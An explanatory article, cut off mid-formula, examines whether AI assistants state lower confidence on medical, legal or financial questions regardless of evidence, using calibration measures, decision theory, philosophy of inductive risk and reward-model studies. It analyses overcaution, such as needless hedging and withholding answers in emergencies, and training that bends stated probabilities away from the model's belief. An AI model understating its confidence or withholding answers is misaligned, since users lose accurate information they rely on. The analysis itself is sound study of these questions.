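# Do AI assistants express less certainty when the stakes are high, whatever the evidence?

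## What it means for an assistant to express certainty

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People ask them about recipes and football, and also about medicines, contracts and debts. Most answers include some signal of how far to rely on them, such as a percentage, a "probably" or a suggestion to see a doctor. A common complaint is that the way developers train assistants makes these signals cautious on any medical, legal or financial question, even if the answer is well established. Testing this complaint requires definitions, because "cautious" can mean several things.

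Suppose an assistant gets two questions a hundred times each, in fresh conversations, and answers each correctly 99 times. The first question is which planet is closest to the sun. The second comes from a man who uses nitroglycerin for chest pain and wants to know whether he can also take sildenafil, the drug in Viagra. The same accuracy on both is a reasonable assumption because the drug interaction is thoroughly documented. Sildenafil strengthens the blood-pressure-lowering effect of nitrates, the family of drugs that includes nitroglycerin. A US prescribing label, NuCare Pharmaceuticals' *SILDENAFIL tablets, for oral use* (2025), therefore lists the combination as contraindicated, meaning that doctors should not prescribe it.

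To the first question the assistant will probably reply "Mercury" and stop. The second answer could come with any of five kinds of caution.

| Form of caution | How the answer might read | What the caution is about |
|---|---|---|
| Lower number | "No, don't combine them. I'm about 80% sure." | The probability that the answer is right |
| Hedge | "Combining them might be unsafe." | The same probability, in words |
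| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI and not a doctor, but no, don't combine them." | The assistant's standing |
| Referral | "No, don't combine them. Talk to your pharmacist." | What the user should do next |
| Abstention | "I can't advise on combining medicines." | Whether to answer at all |

Only a stated number or a hedge directly expresses how likely an answer is to be right. A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" does not, because someone who isn't a doctor can still be certain that nitrates and sildenafil do not mix. Nor does advice to see a pharmacist, which can be useful even when the answer is beyond doubt, since the patient may take other medicines too. When an assistant abstains, the user cannot tell whether it had no answer or withheld one, and withholding can be the better choice when a wrong answer would do enough harm.

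Human institutions mix these forms as well. Britain's National Health Service writes on its patient page, *Sildenafil (Viagra)*, that the drug is "not usually prescribed together with nitrates" and tells people who take nitrates to ask a pharmacist or doctor. It hedges and refers patients elsewhere, even though the American label flatly rules out the combination. According to that label, nobody knows how long after a dose of sildenafil a patient can safely take nitrates. An assistant can therefore fairly hedge on the timing, but hedging on the combination itself makes a settled matter sound open.

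Researchers have to decide which of these forms to count, and the choice can change the result. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted a disclaimer only where the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not qualify. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions and recorded advice to consult a professional separately from AI or medical disclaimers.

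### Belief and expressed certainty

A model's belief in an answer is the probability it in effect assigns to that answer being right. We say "in effect" because it is unclear whether language models have beliefs in the way people do. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that such states plausibly exist but that current evidence does not settle the question. They also warn that, even if the states exist, the usual measurements may not track them.

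Keeling and Street describe three of those measurements, using the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The first is to ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher did, and take its reply, say 75%, at face value. The second is to ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers. If 40 are "David Fincher" and the rest are split between Sofia Coppola and Quentin Tarantino, the estimate is about 40%. The third is to present the claim with the options "true" and "false" and read off the probability the model assigns to "true". Some researchers also look for a trace of the estimate in the model's internal activity, though these methods are more exploratory.

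Each estimate has a weakness. Repeated answers measure consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look fully convinced of it. That may accurately describe what the model believes, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true. Many commercial systems don't give outsiders access to word probabilities. Asking the model directly is the easiest method and perhaps the least trustworthy. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with word probabilities in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 for a similar comparison.

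Expressed certainty is how sure an assistant sounds or states that it is, in words or as a number. A researcher can treat a stated percentage as an estimate of the assistant's belief or as the expression under study, but not both in one experiment, because testing whether an assistant understates its belief requires a separate estimate of that belief to compare with the percentage. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the match between belief and expressed certainty "faithful uncertainty". When the two match, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one.

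Hedges are harder to check against a standard. The term goes back to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1973 challenged the view that sentences are simply true or false. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on a later account by Bruce Fraser, in which hedges let speakers show how far they commit themselves to a claim. Commitment is less precise than probability. In research that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

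People also hedge for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Ulmer and colleagues cite findings that speakers hedge more when talking to a boss or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious, as with a poor financial decision. Listeners seem to allow for this, since they took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A model that learns from human text could therefore pick up the link between stakes and hedging before any developer rewards or punishes its tone.

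### Calibration

Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and says it is 90% sure of each. If 90 are right, the assistant is calibrated. If 70 are right, it is overconfident, and if 99 are right, it is underconfident. Calibration describes the whole set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single one.

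With answers at many confidence levels, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Each of the three assistants in the example has all its answers in one bin, and their errors are 0, 0.20 and 0.09. Because the error uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether an assistant is overconfident or underconfident.

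Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The same three assistants score 0.09, 0.25 and 0.018, so the underconfident one comes out best, because it is right most often. Stating 99% would have improved its score to 0.0099. An accurate model can therefore be too cautious and still get a good Brier score, which makes the excessive caution easy to miss.

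Pooling different subjects can also hide miscalibration. An assistant might answer 100 trivia questions and 100 medical questions, all with 90% confidence, and get 85 of the trivia questions and 95 of the medical questions right. Its pooled calibration error is zero, because 180 of 200 answers (90%) are right, even though it is overconfident on trivia and underconfident on medicine.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding "this may not be accurate" to every medical reply has the same defect.

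Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate three signals a calibration study might test: the probabilities a model assigns to words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. They point out that a model can do well on one and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, so they have to judge a model's certainty from its stated confidence and its hedging.

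### Preference training

To build an assistant, developers first train a network on internet text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Developers then train it further on example conversations.

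Preference training comes after that. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The model produces several answers to the same question.
2. Human judges, or an automated judge standing in for them, mark which answers are better.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those marks.
4. The assistant produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

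This training loop doesn't compare stated confidence with the truth unless somebody builds that comparison in. The assistant learns to use wording that scores well. Judges who like a firm tone will push it towards firmness, and Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that some reward models score hedged statements lower. Judges who mark down medical answers without a warning will push it towards warnings. Both pressures can affect the same model at once, because one can reduce hedging while the other adds warnings.

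Some developers write the criteria down as rubrics, which makes this easier to see. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives examples from medicine. For a question about complications in pregnancy, one criterion rewards cautious phrasing such as "least likely" over a claim of zero risk. For a question about a patient with facial drooping and slurred speech, another rewards an answer that avoids direct medical advice and, where appropriate, includes a "disclaimer" to seek immediate medical attention, which is strictly a referral. A model could learn to refer people to medical care without learning to phrase its claims cautiously, and it would then make those referrals in confident language.

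### The stakes effect and how to test for it

The stakes of a question are the harm that follows if the user relies on a wrong answer. The stakes effect is the certainty an assistant expresses on a high-stakes question minus the certainty it expresses on a low-stakes question, when the evidence for both answers is equally strong. The complaint about cautious assistants is a claim about this difference. Suppose an assistant is right 99 times in 100 on both the planet question and the pill question. If it states 99% confidence on the planet question and 80% on the pill question, the stakes effect is minus 19 percentage points. If it states 99% on both and adds "ask your pharmacist" to the pill answer, the stakes effect on its stated confidence is zero, though it has become more cautious in another way.

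A fair test must vary only the stakes and keep the evidence behind the answers equal. It must also measure each form of caution separately and compare the model before and after preference training.

Equal evidence has to mean evidence that the model can use, since a model may be unreliable on a fact that textbooks treat as settled. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) screened for this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They sampled 150 questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. That threshold is a little low for the purpose, because a model that is right 80% of the time has reason to sound less sure than one that is right every time.

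Varying only the stakes is difficult. Comparing medical questions with trivia also changes the subject, the vocabulary and usually the difficulty. Ulmer and colleagues found that hedging words and percentages occur at very different rates in different kinds of text, so a model might hedge about drugs merely because writers in that genre do. Luo and colleagues kept the fact the same and changed the task. They gave the model a document containing a false claim and asked it to use the document, in one version for something like a personal blog and in another for something like an official leaflet. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, instead varied the penalty for a wrong answer. This isolates the stakes better, though a penalty in a prompt is very different from a man with chest pain. Researchers must also keep the way they offer the option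 of not answering fixed, because *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an instruction to abstain changed the abstention rate more than the size of the penalty did.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) shows how much a model's apparent overconfidence can depend on which form of expression is measured. The researchers gave one small model short stories that left a question open, such as which of two remaining boxes held a pencil. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

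Linking a stakes effect to training requires comparing the model before and after that training. Without this comparison, a cautious answer about sildenafil could equally come from the internet text that the base model learned from. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models in their base and finished versions. They ran the finished versions with and without the chat format to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The finished versions were worse calibrated in both cases, and *SupportCal* (2026) reports the same general pattern on medical questions. But finished models have usually been trained on example conversations as well as on preferences, so the comparison cannot show that preference training alone caused the change. Testing that requires a copy of the model saved between the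 two stages.

Few studies meet all four requirements. Luo and colleagues nearly meet the first two and record refusals separately from warnings about the false claim, but they tested only finished models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison but did not vary the stakes. Most work is narrower still. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), evaluations have generally looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, often in only a few models.

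## When stakes should change an answer and when they should not

An assistant can be right to become more cautious when a mistake could do harm. Under decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, high stakes can justify withholding an answer or suggesting that the user check it first, but they almost never justify stating a lower probability that the answer is right.

### The threshold for answering

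Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs $L$, and no answer leaves the user where they started, at 0. If the assistant's belief in its answer is $p$, the expected value of answering is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times L$$

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this value is zero or more, which means that $p(1+L)$ must be at least $L$. The assistant should therefore answer only if

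$$p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Because the gain from a right answer is 1, $L$ is also the penalty ratio, which is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by that gain. Wang and colleagues tested models against the same rule and found that they mostly failed to follow it.

An assistant with a belief of 0.95 should answer at $L = 9$, where the threshold is 0.90 and the expected value of answering is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. It should abstain at $L = 99$, where the threshold is 0.99 and the expected value of answering is 0.95 − 4.95 = −4. The best choice changes from answering to abstaining at a penalty ratio of 19. The belief is 0.95 in both cases because a larger penalty for a mistake doesn't make the mistake more likely.

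Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the rule in reverse, choosing a threshold $t$ and deriving the penalty $t/(1-t)$. They propose stating both in the instructions of AI tests. Most current tests penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank, which makes the threshold zero, so a model gets the best score by always guessing. Ideally the penalty would reflect real-world harm, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty also builds in a fixed attitude to risk.

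The size of the stakes matters less than it seems. Weatherson (2017), in *Interest-Relative Invariantism*, gives a more general version of the rule, in which a safe option is worth $S$, and a risky one is worth $G$ if a claim is true and $B$ if it is false. The risk is worth taking when

$$\frac{S-B}{G-S} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain, so multiplying all three payoffs by a thousand doesn't change it. Even trivial choices can therefore have a high threshold. In *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, Weatherson describes a man who is at most 95% sure where a shop is. Not checking the map on his phone saves him a few seconds, while a wrong turn wastes perhaps twenty times as much time. His threshold is 20/21, or just over 95.2%, so he should check. Weatherson suspects that people associate caution with high stakes because large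 losses are much easier to come by than large gains.

Failing to answer can also do harm, as when a parent asks whether a child who swallowed some tablets needs an ambulance. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 99 and no answer loses 10, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.99 to (99 − 10)/100 = 0.89. An assistant with 0.95 confidence in its answer should now give it. Developers who set no penalty for abstaining will make their assistants withhold answers too often in emergencies.

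The penalty also differs between answers to the same question. Wrongly telling the man with chest pain that he can combine nitroglycerin and sildenafil could seriously harm him, while wrongly telling him not to would deprive him of a drug he could have taken. With penalty ratios of, say, 99 and 1, the assistant needs to be 0.99 confident to call the combination safe but only 0.50 confident to advise against it. High stakes are therefore a poor reason to hedge the warning.

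### How training can bend the reported probability

Some assistants also state how sure they are, and then the developers' scoring method determines which number it pays to state. One common method is the logarithmic score. If the assistant reports a probability $r$, it scores $\ln r$ when its answer is right and $\ln(1-r)$ when it is wrong. A report of 0.95 scores about −0.05 if the answer is right and −3.0 if it is wrong, and scores closer to zero are better. With belief $p$, the expected score is

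$$p \ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$$

We find the best report by setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero, which gives $p/r = (1-p)/(1-r)$, and so $r = p$. The assistant does best by reporting exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a method that uses such a rule to train language models to state their confidence.

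If the developers want the assistant to take more care over medicine, they could make each medical question count nine times as much as a trivia question. This multiplies the whole expected score by nine, but the maximum stays at $r = p$, so an assistant with a belief of 0.95 would still do best to report 0.95. Medical mistakes would have more influence on the model's parameters during training, which might make its medical answers more accurate.

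Alternatively, the developers could penalise only false assurance more heavily, by multiplying the score for wrong answers by $k$. The expected score becomes

$$p \ln r + k(1-p)\ln(1-r)$$

Setting the derivative to zero now gives

$$r = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

For a belief of 0.95 and $k = 9$, the best report is 0.95/1.40, or about 0.68. If the same developers score trivia with $k = 1$, the assistant will report 95% on trivia and 68% on medicine, even though its belief is the same in both. The scoring alone produces this stakes effect of minus 27 percentage points.

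| Belief | Best report at k = 1 | Best report at k = 9 | Best report at k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The lopsided penalty distorts the odds by dividing them by $k$. A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the answer is right, which fall to about 2 to 1 at $k = 9$. A user who knew $k$ could recover the original odds by multiplying by $k$, but users don't know it, and it might differ from one subject to the next.

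A report distorted by the stakes also makes people count the stakes twice. Suppose a user faces a penalty ratio of 9 and so needs a probability of at least 90% before acting. The assistant's belief of 95% is high enough, but it reports 68%, so the user decides not to act. The scoring already lowered the number to account for the penalty for error, and the user, who reasonably reads it as a probability, accounts for the penalty again.

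Penalizing needless doubt more than false assurance produces overconfidence. If judges dislike needless doubt twice as much, $k$ is one half, and an assistant with a belief of 0.95 reports about 0.97.

Ordinary preference training does not apply a logarithmic score to stated percentages. Judges compare whole answers, and training may not reach the best-scoring behaviour. The derivation therefore shows how a stakes effect could arise, but not that it does. Still, a judge who penalises a wrong reassurance about chest pain far more than an unnecessary "might" applies the same kind of lopsided penalty. Developers could describe either this or giving whole questions more weight as "taking medical questions seriously", but only the lopsided penalty pushes an assistant to understate its belief.

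### Inductive risk

In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued over whether the seriousness of a possible error should affect scientists' conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Weighing such mistakes is an ethical matter, so Rudner concluded that scientists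 make value judgments as part of their scientific work.

Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner's argument is close to the threshold rule. An assistant that flatly says "No, don't combine them" is doing what Rudner calls accepting a hypothesis, and the stakes can properly affect whether it should.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates, each with the same probability of being free from defects. As Rudner would predict, we might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine. But the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis that the vaccine is free from live virus how people will use it. A doctor may want to inoculate a child, and a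 vet a pet monkey. If the probability is 0.95, the vet's penalty ratio is 9 and the doctor's is 99, the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should not. Applying the doctor's strict standard to both would only deprive the vet of a usable vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should either give both of them the same probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

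Assistants have the same problem, since a novelist checking a plot and a man holding both pills might type the same question about sildenafil. Jeffrey's reasoning supports giving both people the same probability, whatever else the answer includes. But an assistant talks to one person at a time and can ask what the answer is for, so separate decisions are more practical for it than for a scientist publishing a paper.

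Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.95, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that the objection was one of the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his account needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it looked nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

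Rudner's objection applies to assistants, because a model's estimate of its own reliability can be wrong, but this doesn't justify stating a lower probability when the stakes are high. Suppose the right probability is equally likely to be 0.90 or 1.00. The expected value of answering is linear in $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, so a single decision depends only on the average, 0.95. If the assistant's estimates are usually too high, it should correct them, and it should make the same correction on trivia as on high-stakes questions if the error is the same in both.

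*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a different difficulty for Jeffrey. People treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists bear some responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. They also take inductive risks long before they have a result to report. In studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals, researchers choose how big a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as statistically significant. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Reducing both errors takes a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Officials who later use the findings may never learn about such choices.

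Developers make comparable choices when they decide which medical sources to train on and which answers to mark as correct, so a model's 95% involves value judgments. But Douglas gives values only an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence is enough, and agrees with Hempel that they can't count as evidence for or against a claim. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016), in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, argue that supporters of the argument from inductive risk share this assumption with their opponents. So even philosophers who want values to play a larger role in science provide little support for an assistant that lowers 95% to 80% because the subject is medicine.

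A small stakes effect might be defensible in hedging words where the same effect in stated percentages would not be. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. An assistant that answers in ordinary language has to choose, for example, between "probably" and "almost certainly" for a belief of 0.95. Neither phrase means exactly 0.95, so it is reasonable to consider which misreading would do more harm.

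### Whether stakes affect knowledge

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and hold that whether someone knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for them at the time. Stanley (2005) argues for this view, called pragmatic encroachment, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*.

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, illustrate the idea with two travellers at a Boston station. The first is going to Providence to see friends and doesn't much care whether the train stops at Foxboro on the way. A stranger says that it does, because someone told him so when he bought his ticket. The second traveller, whose career depends on getting to Foxboro soon, overhears the stranger. Intuitively, the first traveller knows that the train stops there and the second had better check, although both have the same evidence.

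Fantl and McGrath support their case with an argument as well as intuition. If you know that the train stops at Foxboro, and that boarding is best if it does, then you know that boarding is best, so it is rational to board. But it is not rational for the desperate traveller to board without checking, so that traveller doesn't know that the train stops at Foxboro.

This argument applies to knowledge but not to probability. Fantl and McGrath state that having a lot at stake doesn't affect how probable a claim is, except in rare cases where someone has special background information. If the stranger's remark makes a stop at Foxboro 95% likely, it does so for both travellers. On this view, an assistant could rightly say "I know" when little depends on the answer and stop saying it when a lot does, but it should report 95% in both cases.

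Other philosophers explain the train cases without making knowledge depend on stakes. Fantl and McGrath discuss Richard Foley, who distinguishes rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which also takes account of a person's other goals and limited time. The standard for responsible belief rises with the importance of the issue, but the standard for rational belief does not. They also quote Keith Lehrer, who thinks a person may know something and still be right not to say "I know" when much depends on it, because saying so amounts to giving one's word. These disagreements make little difference to how an assistant should state a probability.

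Experiments have also cast doubt on the intuitions behind pragmatic encroachment. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) gave 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries a story about Bob, who wants to deposit money but finds a long queue at the bank. He says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday because he was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In one version the deposit isn't urgent. In the other, an important cheque will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday. Among the 3,530 people who correctly identified the stakes, 85% said Bob's claim to know was true in the low-stakes version and 82% in the high-stakes version. When a stricter question let them answer that Bob only thought he knew, 63% and 58% still said he knew. Both differences were statistically significant but very small.

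Other designs produce much bigger effects. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, asked people to imagine that they had just said "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then received a phone call. The claim was withdrawn by 7% of people after a call about dinner, 53% after a call revealing that a missed deposit would be a disaster, and 95% after a call containing evidence that the bank might be closed. Some people may never have accepted the original claim, so a second experiment excluded anyone who declined to make it. Of those who remained, 43% still withdrew it when the stakes rose, compared with 6% after the neutral call.

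The way researchers ask the question seems to explain much of the disagreement. Porter and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, tested people in 17 populations. When the story fixed the evidence, stakes had no effect on whether people said a character knew something. When people had to say how much evidence the character would need, they asked for more at high stakes. This second result may not be about knowledge. Weatherson cites a study by Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer that used a story about a student checking an essay for typos. Participants said the student had to check more times at high stakes before *knowing* there were none, but they said the same about *guessing* it. They may only have been saying how careful the student ought to be.

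Shurakov's results are a reasonable guide to how people use the words "I know", and many speakers evidently do take those words back when the stakes rise. But neither Shurakov nor Rose and colleagues asked participants how likely the bank was to be open. Their results don't show whether people's probabilities changed too, so they aren't a human precedent for an assistant that lowers its stated confidence.

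### Good reasons to qualify a high-stakes answer

An assistant can have good reasons to qualify answers about medicine or law more than answers about planets. Common reasons are that it lacks facts about the user, that the user needs more certainty before acting, and that the answer is easy to check. A researcher who compares only the wording of the answers can mistake any of these for a stakes effect.

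An assistant correctly reports its belief when it sounds less sure because it lacks facts about the user that affect the answer. Whether a man can safely take sildenafil depends on what else he takes, while the planet closest to the sun is the same for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that sildenafil is safe for 99% of men who don't take nitrates and for none who do, and that 5% of the men who ask take them. If a man asks "Is sildenafil safe for me?" without giving details, the probability that it is safe is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If he adds that he doesn't take nitrates, it rises to 0.99.

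Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call latent context. For example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. Nobody can recognise the error from the question and answer alone. This problem is probably more common in personal questions about medicine, law and money than in trivia, since the answer may depend on the user's kidney function, country or contract. If an assistant expresses less certainty on the personal questions, the cause may therefore be missing facts rather than higher stakes. The assistant's belief about the general rule may be 0.99 while its belief about this particular user is lower, and a study that estimates only the first will wrongly conclude that the assistant understates its belief.

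Researchers can test whether missing facts or high stakes lowered an assistant's certainty by supplying the missing facts. If its certainty then rises to the level of an equally well-supported low-stakes answer, missing facts were the cause, but if it stays low, stakes become a more plausible explanation. The added details must not otherwise change the evidence. For example, a user who writes "my cardiologist is worried about this" raises the apparent stakes but also reveals that he has a heart problem. Fantl and McGrath allow for rare cases like this, in which learning about the stakes changes the probability.

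When the penalty ratio rises from 9 to 99, the bar for answering rises too, and an assistant with a belief of 0.95 should stop answering. A researcher who codes every abstention as zero confidence would record a collapse in certainty, although the belief hasn't changed. Leaving out the abstentions can also mislead. Suppose the assistant has a belief of 0.95 in half of its answers and 0.995 in the other half. At a ratio of 9 it should give all of them, with an average belief of about 0.97. At 99 it should give only those it holds at 0.995. An assistant that reports its beliefs perfectly would then seem to become more confident as the stakes rise, because the average no longer includes its less certain answers.

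An assistant can also meet a higher confidence threshold by making a less specific claim. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence exceeds the threshold. For example, if an assistant doubts only how many hours apart sildenafil and nitrates can safely be taken, it could state the danger plainly and leave out the number when the stakes are high. The answer would sound vaguer, but the assistant would be more confident in it.

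**Advice to check.** Checking can be worthwhile even when the assistant is almost certain. Suppose a pharmacist always knows the right answer and asking one costs the user $c$. The user then gets the full benefit of 1 minus $c$. Acting on the assistant's answer straight away is worth $p - (1-p)L$. Checking is the better choice when

$$c < (1-p)(1+L)$$

With a belief of 0.95 and a penalty ratio of 9, checking is worthwhile if the effort it takes is below 0.5, where 1 is the benefit of a right answer. At a ratio of 99, checking is better than acting on the answer unchecked if the effort is below 5, though a user who could also do nothing would not accept more than 1. Even with a belief of 0.999, checking at that ratio is worth an effort of up to 0.1, and a short phone call could easily take less. The calculation assumes that the check settles the matter, and a pharmacist who merely consults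 the source the assistant relied on adds less. But a pharmacist may also know about the patient's other medicines, so a referral can fill in missing facts.

Referrals should therefore become more common as the stakes rise, even if the assistant's belief and stated confidence stay the same. This makes it risky to have human or automated judges rate how certain a whole reply sounds. They might rate "No, don't combine them. Talk to your pharmacist" as less certain than "No", although both make the same claim with the same certainty.

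## What preference training and developers' written rules reward

Preference training can make an assistant more cautious or less. Reward models tend to score an answer lower if it contains a hedge, even when the answer is right. But scoring rubrics for sensitive subjects award points for disclaimers, referrals and sometimes hedges.

### Reward models and hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five publicly available reward models score hedged answers. They took questions from four test sets covering school mathematics, factual knowledge, mixed reasoning and exams in 57 subjects. They wrote two versions of each answer, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The question and the answer stayed the same, so any difference in score came from the wording.

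A reward model that is competent in the subject should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a direct wrong answer. But all five models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to only the right answer also reduced how often the models scored it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

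| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Loss after the correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 46% of the time on the exam questions. Training an assistant on those scores would therefore favor the direct wrong answer more often.

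The preference for directness also barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On exam questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time. Where it ranked them wrongly, and some doubt was therefore warranted, it still preferred the direct version 98.6% of the time.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had already found this bias in DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models. They asked for the capitals of various countries and had the model score replies that opened with different phrases. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86.

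Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the human ratings used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking emphasis. But the differences are small, and the paired texts differed in content as well as tone, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the wording.

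The newer study shows that better reward models are still biased. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, but it performs close to chance on the mathematics questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its smaller loss is therefore not evidence that reward models have become more biased.

### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the activity for hedged answers, averaged it for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity $\mathbf{h}$ of each new answer before the model computed its score:

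$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

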